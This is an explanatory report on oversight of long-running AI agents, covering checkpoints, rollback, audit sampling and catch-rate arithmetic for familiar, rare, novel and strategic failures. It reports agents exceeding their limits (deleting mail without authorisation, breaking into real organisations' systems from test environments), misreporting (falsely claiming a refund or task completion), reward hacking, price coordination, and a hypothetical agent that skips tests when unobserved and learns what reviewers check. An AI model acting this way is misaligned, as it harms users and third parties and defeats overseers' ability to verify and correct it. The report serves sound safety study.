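# Does oversight designed for predictable AI agent failures also catch unpredictable ones?

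## AI agents, their oversight, and what makes a failure predictable

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search, a code editor or a mail client, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and manage inboxes, and a single run can last for hours with nobody reading along. Because agents make mistakes, companies add safeguards. Engineers have mostly tuned these to failures they have already seen, especially agents losing track of their instructions in long tasks. It is much less clear how well the same safeguards stop failures that are rarer, of a new kind, or chosen by an agent that takes the safeguards into account.

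A model by itself only turns input into output. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its context, runs the tools it calls and records its steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so an agent's failure may come from the model or the harness. The full record of a run, called the transcript, contains the messages, any visible reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. A transcript can differ from what happened. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the airline's database may or may not hold a reservation, so whoever oversees the agent has to check the database.

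Four safeguards come up often. A checkpoint is a saved state of a run that an operator can restore after something goes wrong. Audit sampling means reviewing a chosen fraction of runs or actions, usually afterward. A monitor is an automated check, often another language model, that scores an agent's steps or whole runs and raises alarms. A kill switch is a way to halt one or more agents, together with the rule for when to use it.

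### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can exist without causing an error, and many errors never affect the system's service.

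An experiment with an inbox shows all three, but understanding it requires knowing how agents handle long tasks. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) at once, a limit called its context window. Windows of 400,000 to a million tokens were common among leading models in early 2026, but long tasks still exceed them. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness has a model summarise the work so far, discards the full history, and lets the agent continue from the summary.

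In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. They based the test on an incident that an alignment director at Meta reported in February 2026, in which an agent deleted her mail although she had told it to confirm first. The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then told the agent to carry on, without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted mail after compaction in 30 of them.

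The fault here is a summariser that may leave out standing instructions. The error is a summary without the instruction, which occurred in 75 of the 100 sessions. The failure is the deletion of mail, which followed in 28 of those 75. A reviewer who checked every summary for the missing instruction would have flagged 75 sessions, including 47 in which the agent deleted nothing. The reviewer would also have missed two sessions in which the agent deleted mail even though the summary kept the instruction. There is evidently a second fault that better summaries would not fix. When the experimenters repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions.

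All of this depends on a notion of correct service, which the written specification may get wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The grader recorded a failure because the result didn't match the specification. An automated monitor has the same weakness, since it can only compare an agent's behaviour with somebody's idea of what should happen.

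### Four kinds of failure

Whether a failure is predictable depends on who is predicting it. One team can expect a failure that surprises another, so it makes sense to judge predictability by what the designers of the oversight knew when they designed it.

A failure is familiar if the people who set up the oversight already knew its kind, its signs and roughly how often it happens. For anyone who sets up oversight in late 2026, one example is the inbox agent that deletes mail after its context is compacted.

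A rare failure is one that happens too seldom to have appeared in testing, whether or not it is a known kind of failure. Suppose a travel-booking agent charges a customer twice because the payment service timed out between the charge and the confirmation. Most engineers know this kind of bug, but if it occurs once in 50,000 bookings, a test of 2,000 bookings has a 96% chance of missing it.

A novel failure is one of a kind the designers did not anticipate. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine business to run, with $500 in cash and a $2 daily fee. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to restock the machine and declared the business closed. When the fee kept being charged, the agent wrote an email to the FBI reporting a cybercrime, then answered every prompt to continue by insisting that the business no longer existed. It is hard to imagine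 anyone writing a rule for this in advance, but a check on daily sales would have shown that something was wrong.

In a strategic failure, the agent chooses what to do based on the oversight it expects. A coding agent might run the full set of tests when it expects a reviewer and skip them when it doesn't. The reviewed runs then look fine but provide little evidence about how the agent behaves in unreviewed ones.

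These categories overlap. A failure is rare if it seldom happens, novel if it is of a new kind, and strategic because of what the agent's choice depends on, so the same failure can be both rare and novel. Designers may well anticipate strategic failures in general without knowing what form one will take. Failures also change category as people learn about them. The vending machine breakdown was novel in February 2025, but a team that has read the transcripts can now test for it.

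A list of familiar failures can also go out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes Andon Labs, which built Vending-Bench, as saying that the best models no longer struggle with the long-term coherence the benchmark was designed to measure. Its successor simulates a full year and adds adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on the new version with about $8,017. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it did so partly by falsely telling a customer it had processed a refund and by trying to coordinate prices with competitors. A monitor that looked for confused agents would probably have flagged little in that run.

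Coherence may still be a problem in some settings, however. In *MerchantBench*, a year-long simulation of an online store, the best tested combination of model and harness ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Some of that gap may come from poor trading rather than incoherence.

### Why memory loss counts as familiar

Memory loss is among the best-documented AI agent failures, and two papers describe what kind of failure it is. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls it summarization drift and gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives the first summary but is gone by the third. This example is an illustration, not a measurement. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts distorted by repeated summarizing from poor working habits that an agent's stored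 memory reinforces.

A summariser compacting an agent's history has to guess what the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that about 90% of the failures caused by compaction were omissions. Most of the rest were distortions, as when an instruction to remove some function calls from one file became an instruction to remove them everywhere. The researchers let agents continue from the original history while a second model wrote the summary, so they could see where the two diverged. The first visible divergence came within three steps in 88% of the coding cases and in every web-browsing case. Without that comparison there is no warning, because each of the agent's steps is consistent with its summary.

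In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) measured how often project constraints survive repeated summarising. They planted 20 constraints in a simulated conversation of 88 turns, each of which went against what a model would do by default. For example, one set a retry limit of seven instead of three, and another banned a popular caching database because the client had vetoed it. The conversation stated each constraint once, in passing, much as decisions come up in real projects. A model then summarised the conversation several times, with more work between summaries. Averaged over five repetitions, 91% of the constraints survived one round, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. When a constraint was lost, the model went back to the usual default without reporting a gap.

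The exact percentages deserve some caution. Zahn and Chana propose a rival memory system, so they had a reason to make summaries look bad. They also used a short conversation, about 23,000 characters, and compressed it to roughly one thirty-first of its length by the third round. Their results on plain facts are not very consistent. In one experiment Claude still answered 40% of questions after 37-fold compression, while in another Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none after fivefold compression. The loss clearly depends a good deal on the set-up.

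The direction is better supported. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three rules against cheating in tasks where agents rebuild a program from its observable behaviour. The average summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before, and nothing restores a lost rule. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per compaction, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may drop even fewer.

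In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries lost about 6% of the instructions on what to build, 36% of those on how to work, and 37% of those on what to leave alone. The instructions that oversight relies on most are therefore the most likely to be lost. An agent can often recover a feature request by rereading its own files, but an instruction to stay out of a folder may exist only in the conversation.

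Wang and colleagues measured a far lower survival rate, 17% on average, mostly with smaller models and histories of around 100,000 tokens. With histories of 10,000 tokens, the rate reached about 90% in one of their settings. Designers can therefore expect some instructions to be lost, and more with long histories and repeated summaries, but they still have to measure the rate on their own system. Knowing that instructions get lost is enough to design a simple remedy. The same team had a small model copy each standing instruction into a separate list and attached the list to every summary, which kept over 90% of the instructions in all three of their main settings. This works well against lost instructions but does not protect against an agent that still has the instruction in its context and deletes the mail anyway.

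Lost rules do not explain every failure. Some agents in the program-rebuilding tasks engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a task's score in a way its designers did not intend. Salle and colleagues report that this began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the agents' context.

### Goal drift, and a complication

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal as a task goes on. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) measure it as deviation from a neutral baseline, either when the environment offers competing goals or after the agent has pursued some other goal as a means to an end. Every agent they tested drifted more strongly when the task demanded adaptation over a long period and when they applied adversarial pressure. Zahn and Chana also use the term when compaction removes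 a constraint from the context, but that memory loss is worth distinguishing from drift that occurs while the instruction is still there. Drift is familiar in the sense that designers know this kind of failure and the conditions that make it worse.

Vending-Bench gives reason to doubt that long runs go wrong when the context fills up, a point that a harness can measure exactly. The harness showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, and the agent could keep notes in separate stores. Every model had runs that derailed. Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day a model's context filled and the day it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its context filled.

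The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. It is based on the averages of nine models, and without Gemini 2.0 Pro it is about 0.81. An agent that stops selling after its memory has filled may have lost information it needed, so late breakdowns do not rule out forgetting as a cause.

The transcripts are more persuasive. Typically, the agent treated an order as delivered on the morning of its due date and sent a helper agent to restock the machine. The helper reported an error because the goods would not arrive until later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent turned to irrelevant actions and rarely returned to the task. It had misread the situation, and an alarm tied to context size would not have detected that. Someone could have confidently predicted that some runs would break down without knowing which ones, on which day, or what would trigger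 the breakdown.

### A yardstick for safeguards

For a safeguard to work, three things have to happen. The failure must leave some trace in what the safeguard gets to see, the safeguard must recognise that trace as a failure, and somebody or something must then act before the harm is done. The share of failures a safeguard catches is the product:

catch rate = P(observed) × P(recognised, if observed) × P(stopped in time, if recognised)

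Each factor is conditional on the one before, so multiplying them does not assume that they are independent. Because the catch rate is their product, it cannot exceed the smallest of the three.

A hypothetical monitor for inbox agents reads 90% of runs, flags 80% of the unauthorised deletions in those runs, and leads to a halt in time for 75% of the deletions it flags. Its catch rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. Out of 100 such failures, the monitor reads 90, flags 72 and stops 54. Its miss rate, the share of real failures it does not flag, is 28%, but 46 of the 100 failures still do damage.

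If the same monitor recognises only 20% of failures of a kind its designers never considered, the catch rate for those failures is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.135, a quarter of the rate for familiar ones. That ratio is one way to measure transfer, the extent to which a safeguard tuned to familiar failures also stops other kinds. A perfect halting mechanism would raise the catch rate from 54% to 72% for familiar failures, but only from 13.5% to 18% for novel ones. Doubling recognition of novel failures would raise their catch rate to 27%.

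Whether oversight catches a failure in time depends on the harm. An hour's delay may not matter for a draft report but is too long for a payment. An audit that finds a bad run a month later is too late for that run, although it may prevent the next one. Observing failures also takes effort. Someone who follows only an agent's task scores will rarely notice that it has lost rules, because in tests by Salle and colleagues, the scores of the models with the largest context windows barely changed with how often the harness compacted their history.

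A company can estimate all three factors for familiar failures from past cases. For rare failures it has few cases or none, and for novel ones it has to guess from failures that seem similar. Even a careful estimate may not hold for strategic failures, because an agent that behaves differently when it expects a check can change the factors.

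## Checkpoints and rollback

With a checkpoint, an operator can respond to a failure by returning the run to a saved state and letting the agent try again. Checkpoints don't detect failures, so they help only with the last factor in the catch rate, and only after something else has raised an alarm. Databases and long scientific computations have relied on this method for decades, and agent products such as Claude Code, Cursor and LangGraph now offer versions of it.

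### Save, detect, choose, restore, resume

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system whose harness saves the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace before each model decision. An agent that judges itself stuck can ask to rewind. It then gets a list of saved points with a summary of what happened after each one, picks a point, and writes a note on what it has learned. The harness restores the files and the conversation, adds the note, and lets the agent resume.

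In one task, an agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue some test files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. The agent ran the catalogue tool in the wrong mode, and the tool overwrote all six with valid images. An agent that carried on from there made new malformed files, which didn't match the originals. Another went back to the start after every failure, which recovered the files but discarded its finished repairs, and it still hadn't completed the task after 26 restarts. A third, which could rewind, returned to the moment before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, and finished the task.

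Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding on 82 engineering tasks with agents running GPT-5.4. Restoring both the conversation and the files, with a note, raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Without the note, the rate was 51.2%, lower than with no rewinding. Restoring the conversation but not the files lowered it to 43.9%, presumably because the agent was then wrong about the state of its workspace.

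These results depend a lot on the set-up. After each submission, the benchmark showed the agent the first requirement it had failed, so detecting failures took no effort and was always accurate. Few operators can detect failures that easily and reliably.

Restoring a checkpoint that is too early discards good work, while restoring one that is too late keeps the cause of the failure. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find a stretch of the run that probably contains the error, then pick the latest checkpoint in that stretch at which the cause of the failure is absent. The system also filters what the agent may remember. A note that a certain door is locked stays useful after a restore, but a note that the agent is carrying the key may have become false.

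In simulated science experiments with the model DeepSeek-V3, agents with no recovery method succeeded in 67.9% of tasks. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, notes alone to 70.5%, and both together to 76.8%. An older rollback method that Yu and colleagues ran for comparison reached only 53.5%, well below the rate with no recovery method, and rolled back about three times as often as theirs. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but it suggests that badly aimed rollbacks can do harm.

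### What a restore leaves unchanged

| State | Example | After a restore |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Instructions, tool results, the agent's notes | Returns to the saved version |
| Workspace files | Source code, drafts | Returns to the saved version |
| Running processes | A local server, an open terminal session | Returns only if the harness also saves process state |
| Records in other people's systems | A customer's account, a shared calendar | Stays as the agent left it |
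| Payments and messages | A bank transfer, an email | Stays paid or sent |

Zhuang and colleagues' system covers the first two rows, and general-purpose checkpointing tools can add the third. No snapshot on the agent's side covers the last two, because that state belongs to someone else.

### Faults that go away and faults that come back

Restoring a program and running it again helps only if the second attempt is likely to go differently. In 1985 Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Tandem Computers, used the name Heisenbugs for software faults that vanish on retry and Bohrbugs for those that recur every time. A Heisenbug might appear only when two processes run in an unlucky order, while a Bohrbug might appear whenever the program receives a certain input. Gray conjectured that testing removes most Bohrbugs before release. In the error logs he examined, only one of 132 software faults recurred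 on retry.

That figure may have been unusually favourable. Among serious bugs that users had reported in the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database by about 2000, only 5% to 14% depended on conditions likely to clear up by themselves. The two counts measure different things, since a log records every occurrence of a fault and a bug tracker lists each bug once. Still, it is unsafe to assume that most faults are transient, even in ordinary software.

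For an agent the distinction becomes a matter of degree, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Let q be the chance that an agent repeats its mistake from a given checkpoint. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k restores avoids the mistake is

1 − q^k

An agent that clicked the wrong link might have a 20% chance of failing again after a restore, so a single restore would work 80% of the time. An agent that has misunderstood its task might have a 95% chance of failing again, and five restores would give it only a 23% chance of at least one clean attempt. Someone would also have to identify the clean attempt.

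### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too seldom means losing more work when something fails. A formula that John Young published in 1974 balances these costs:

T = √(2CM)

Here C is the time one save takes, M is the mean time between failures, and T is the best interval between saves. Saving every T minutes takes up a fraction C/T of the running time. A failure happens once every M minutes on average and loses half an interval of work on average, which wastes a further fraction T/(2M). The total is smallest when these two fractions are equal, which gives T = √(2CM).

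If a save takes one minute and failures come every 200 minutes on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 200) = 20 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then each take about 5% of the running time.

The formula assumes that somebody notices each failure at once. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes, a fault begins at minute 65, and nobody notices it until minute 155. The checkpoints from minutes 80, 100, 120 and 140 all contain the fault. The last clean one is from minute 60, so restoring it discards 95 minutes of work instead of the usual ten or so. A harness that keeps only its four latest checkpoints has no clean state to restore.

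Saving more often would hardly help, because the run loses at least 90 minutes of work whatever the interval. Keeping old checkpoints for longer and noticing faults sooner would help. Agents can often save with little overhead, as the system that saves before every decision does, so the delay in noticing a fault probably matters more for them than the interval between saves.

### Where the faults begin

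Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied how long agent faults go unnoticed and how many a restore could repair. They examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. All but seven came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks. For each run, an annotator read the transcript, identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and judged whether restoring the agent's own state to just before that fault would have been enough to repair it.

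In the 88 Who&When runs, the median fault began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. A 100-step run with both median values would go wrong at step 18 and show the symptom at step 85. If the harness saved a checkpoint every ten steps, it would then have one clean checkpoint, from step 10, and seven contaminated ones. Many of the runs were much shorter than 100 steps. The median gap was 5.5 steps, but the longest gap was 126.

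Restoring a checkpoint would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, and the annotator judged that a restore would repeat it. In the other four, the agents shared contaminated state, which restoring one agent does not fix.

The figure of 56 may be too pessimistic. An agent that returns to the point before it made a bad plan may make a better one, especially with a note about what went wrong. Zhuang and colleagues tested something close to this. They took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and started two new attempts from each, both with a message that described the repeated failure and asked the agent to try something different. Agents that could rewind recovered 30% of the runs, compared with 8% for agents that could only carry on, so most runs stayed stuck even with rewinding.

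The 35 runs are also repairable only if someone knows there is a fault and roughly where it began. Wang and colleagues separately assessed which safeguards would have both detected the fault and reached the affected state. A checkpoint would have done both in one of 95 runs.

In 68 runs (72%), the transcript contained information that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. Agents acted on this information in only seven of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. When agents did respond to trouble, they usually retried or made a new plan, and none of these responses fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

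The exact numbers are provisional because the annotator was an AI model, Claude, and the researchers have not yet measured how far human annotators would agree with it. Claude rated its own confidence as high in only 38 cases. Who&When includes human labels for the decisive mistake in each run, and Claude's starting point for the failure fell within one step of the label in 59% of runs. Some disagreement is expected because the human label marks the step whose correction would have saved the run, which may come after the first error. More seriously, Claude judged what "would have sufficed" from transcripts, and nobody restored the runs to test those judgements.

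The sample also leaves out the cases that are hardest to repair with a restore. In 92 of the runs, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system. A restore can probably repair a smaller share of failures among agents that send mail and spend money.

### Actions that happen twice

Suppose a customer asks an agent to transfer $500. The agent sends the money, a later step crashes, and the harness restores the run to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the transfer, so it sends the money again.

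Payment services' standard defence against repeated requests is the idempotency key, a unique reference that the caller attaches to each request. If a second request arrives with the same reference, the service returns the earlier result and moves no money. This works for ordinary programs because they resend the same request. A restored agent writes its request again from scratch and may give it a new reference, in which case the bank records two separate transfers. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

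In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ten trials with one model can't establish a general rate, but the problem evidently also occurs in practice. The researchers found user reports or documentation of related trouble for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, such as emails sent twice or outside changes that remain after a rewind. None of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

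There is more evidence on a related problem, where nothing is restored but a request gets no response and the agent must decide whether to resend it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports results from 25,930 such episodes. In the textbook case, where the request had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, leading models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in just 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent it again before the first one arrived, which led to duplicates in 56% of episodes. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%.

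The agents' own reports gave little warning. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. An agent that reused its original key on a delayed request never caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first attempt or invented a new one for the second. A restored agent is likely to invent a new key, because the restore has removed the original from its context. The harness therefore has to store the key somewhere that a restore does not change.

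Zheng and colleagues go further and propose an effect log, a record of every irreversible action that also survives the restore. When the restored agent makes a call, a small model compares it with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded result without repeating the action. If it differs, for instance in the recipient, the system blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the run. The proposal is plausible, but they have not yet built or tested it. The comparing model could also mistake a repeated call for a new one, or a new call for a repeat. For example, a customer may really want to send the same person $500 twice, and the log would then suppress a legitimate payment.

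A log also depends on the information the service returns. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a local journal of this general kind with two small open-weight models. When a confirmation was lost, retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials without the journal and 52% with it. The journal recorded that the agent had sent a request, but the test provided no way to check with the service whether the request had taken effect. Idempotency keys lowered the rate only to 45%, because just three of the 12 tasks involved a service that supported them.

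Another remedy is a compensating action, which offsets an irreversible change, as a refund offsets a charge. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Planarian that records a compensating action for each remote change and carries out these actions during a rollback. This works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds. Even then, the customer is without the money until the refund arrives, which is why Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. An email has no real equivalent of a refund, because the recipient may already have acted on it by the time the sender follows up with a correction. Requiring permission before such actions is safer than planning to repair the damage.

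### Transfer to rare, novel and strategic failures

Checkpoints also work well for rare failures whose effects stay inside the saved state. Restoring a file doesn't require knowing what damaged it, so a checkpoint kept for ordinary crashes works equally well after a fault that nobody has seen in testing. Rare failures hardly change the best checkpoint schedule. In the earlier example, adding a failure that occurs once every 20,000 minutes lowers the mean time between failures from 200 minutes to 198, and the best interval between checkpoints stays at about 20 minutes.

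Rollback designed for predictable failures works much less well when a rare failure reaches the outside world. The travel-booking agent, for example, charges a customer twice once in 50,000 bookings. A restore would not return the money, and if the checkpoint dates from before the first charge, the agent may charge the customer a third time. Precautions against common faults do not necessarily work against similar but rarer ones, as the jump from 0.5% to 56% in Li's episodes illustrates. An operator who has tested restores only after a clean crash knows little about how they work when a payment is halfway through.

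Restoring a checkpoint can in principle repair a novel failure that nobody understands, as long as the restore goes back far enough. The vending machine agent that declared its business closed could have been restored to the previous morning, before it formed that belief. But somebody first has to notice that something is wrong, and then find a clean checkpoint without knowing what a contaminated one looks like. Locating the mistake is hard even when the kind of failure is known. Wang and colleagues report that the best automated method tested on Who&When identified the decisive step in only 14.2% of runs. An operator can compensate by going back a long way, but this discards more good work and increases the number of outside actions that the agent might repeat.

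If a novel failure comes from the instructions or the model itself, every checkpoint contains its cause, including the first. If the same failure recurs after two or three restores, that is a useful sign of this problem. The operator should then change something, such as the task description or the model, before trying again.

A restore alone does very little against strategic failures. The coding agent that skips its tests when it expects no reviewer would, after going back an hour, be the same model in the same situation with the same reason to skip them, so q is close to 1. A note from the failed attempt could make matters worse if it records what a reviewer objected to, because the agent then learns something about what the reviewer checks. None of the experiments described here involved an agent that took the possibility of a restore into account, so this assessment rests on reasoning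 about the mechanism.

It also matters who can trigger the restore. In Zhuang and colleagues' design, the agent decides when to rewind and writes the note it will later read. That is reasonable for an agent that is stuck and wants to finish its task, but an agent misbehaving on purpose has no reason to rewind. Yu and colleagues add scheduled reviews, which happen whether or not the agent requests one. However, their reviewer uses the same underlying model as the agent, so it may share the agent's blind spots.

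Checkpoints may be more useful for investigating such an agent than for repairing its work. An operator can start several runs from one saved state, vary only the signs that somebody is watching, and compare what the agent does. The operator needs a complete record of every run, including abandoned ones, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

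## Audit sampling and rare failures

A complete record helps only if somebody reads it. People can't read the record of every run of a busy agent, so companies often rely on audit sampling. A small sample is enough to find a common mistake, but finding a rare one can take a sample so large that sampling saves little work.

### The chance of finding a bad run

Suppose that k of a company's runs are bad, and that reviewers pick each run with probability f. They skip any particular bad run with probability 1 − f, and they skip all k of them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad run is therefore

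1 − (1 − f)^k

If ten runs are bad and each run has a 2% chance of being sampled, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad run is 18%. The chance is almost the same if reviewers draw a fixed number of runs instead.

The total number of runs does not appear in the formula. A 2% sample has the same 18% chance of including at least one of ten bad runs whether the company has 1,000 runs or a million, but the company would have to read 20 transcripts in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

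A reviewer also has to recognise a bad run when reading it. If that happens with probability r, each bad run leads to a finding with probability fr, and the chance of at least one finding is

1 − (1 − fr)^k

In the example, a reviewer who recognises half of the bad runs would have just under a 10% chance, down from 18%. If the transcript contains a trace of the failure, f and r are the first two factors of the catch rate. The formula assumes that a reviewer who misses one bad run is no more likely to miss the next, and that agents behave the same way whether or not they expect a review.

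### How much a clean sample proves

Reviewers who find nothing wrong can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a share p of all runs is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean reviews, a company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its runs are bad. To establish that a travel-booking agent charges customers twice in no more than one of 50,000 bookings, it would need 150,000 clean reviews.

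Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. For agents, the equivalent question is how large r is, the share of bad runs that reviewers recognise. If reviewers recognise only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if they cannot recognise the failure at all, a clean sample puts no limit on how often it happens.

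### Anthropic's July 2026 review

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

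The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Four were runs of a single test, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The other two were separate incidents. One involved Claude Mythos 5, and the other involved an unreleased research model that stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

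The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Two of the three affected organisations told Anthropic they hadn't detected anything either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

Some elements of this rare failure were familiar, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier reports on its models, but it had never tested them on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

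When Anthropic searched specifically for internet access, it found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents. A reviewer looking for one sign can search a large archive quickly. In an ordinary audit, the reviewer has to check whether anything at all is wrong with a run, which takes longer and is less reliable.

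Anthropic might not have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, in a few cases in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. The document doesn't give the sample size. The arithmetic below suggests that the office's criticism is fair if the sample was small.

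Anthropic names several checks that would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two companies could have validated every route to the internet before the tests began, monitored the logs during the tests, and reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The first of these checks looks for the fault instead of the failure, and faults are often much easier to sample. Only six runs ended in a break-in, but an open connection probably affected many more. If it affected 300 of the 141,006 runs, a 1% sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer would have had to test the connection or read the network log, since the transcript of an agent that never tried to go online would look normal.

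### What a random sample would have found

The table applies the formulas to the six affected runs. These are calculations from Anthropic's counts, not figures that Anthropic published.

| Share of runs sampled | Runs to read | Chance of a finding if reviewers recognise every bad run | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 26% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 95% | 73% |
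| 100% | 141,006 | 100% | 98% |

A reviewer who read 1,410 transcripts would most likely have found no break-ins. By the rule of three, the reviewer could then have concluded with 95% confidence that no more than one run in 470 was affected. That limit is about 50 times the true rate of one in about 23,500, so the sample could not have distinguished six break-ins from 300.

Sampling is somewhat more effective than the calculation makes it look, because reviewers don't have to find every incident. A 10% sample had only about a one in 300 chance of including all three, but one affected run would have been enough to start a directed search, and the search in July took two days.

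How reviewers choose the sample also matters. If they pick whole tests at random and read every run of each, the four runs of one test give them only one chance to find a failure, and a 10% sample would find one only 27% of the time. Sampling individual runs is better for finding failures that cluster.

Auditors need to read far fewer transcripts to find a more frequent failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. A random sample of 12 of the 122 transcripts would have had a 66% chance of including at least one of those ten, compared with the 47% chance from reading 14,101 of Anthropic's transcripts.

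A sample might still have come too late to stop the actions, which took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed them when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and only then reviewed the full set.

### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

Sampling works best when the harm is spread over many runs. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 100,000 requests a month and makes a $10 mistake in 2% of them, which costs $20,000 a month. A random sample of 1,000 runs would contain about 20 mistakes. The company could estimate the error rate at roughly 1% to 3% and would have plenty of examples to learn from.

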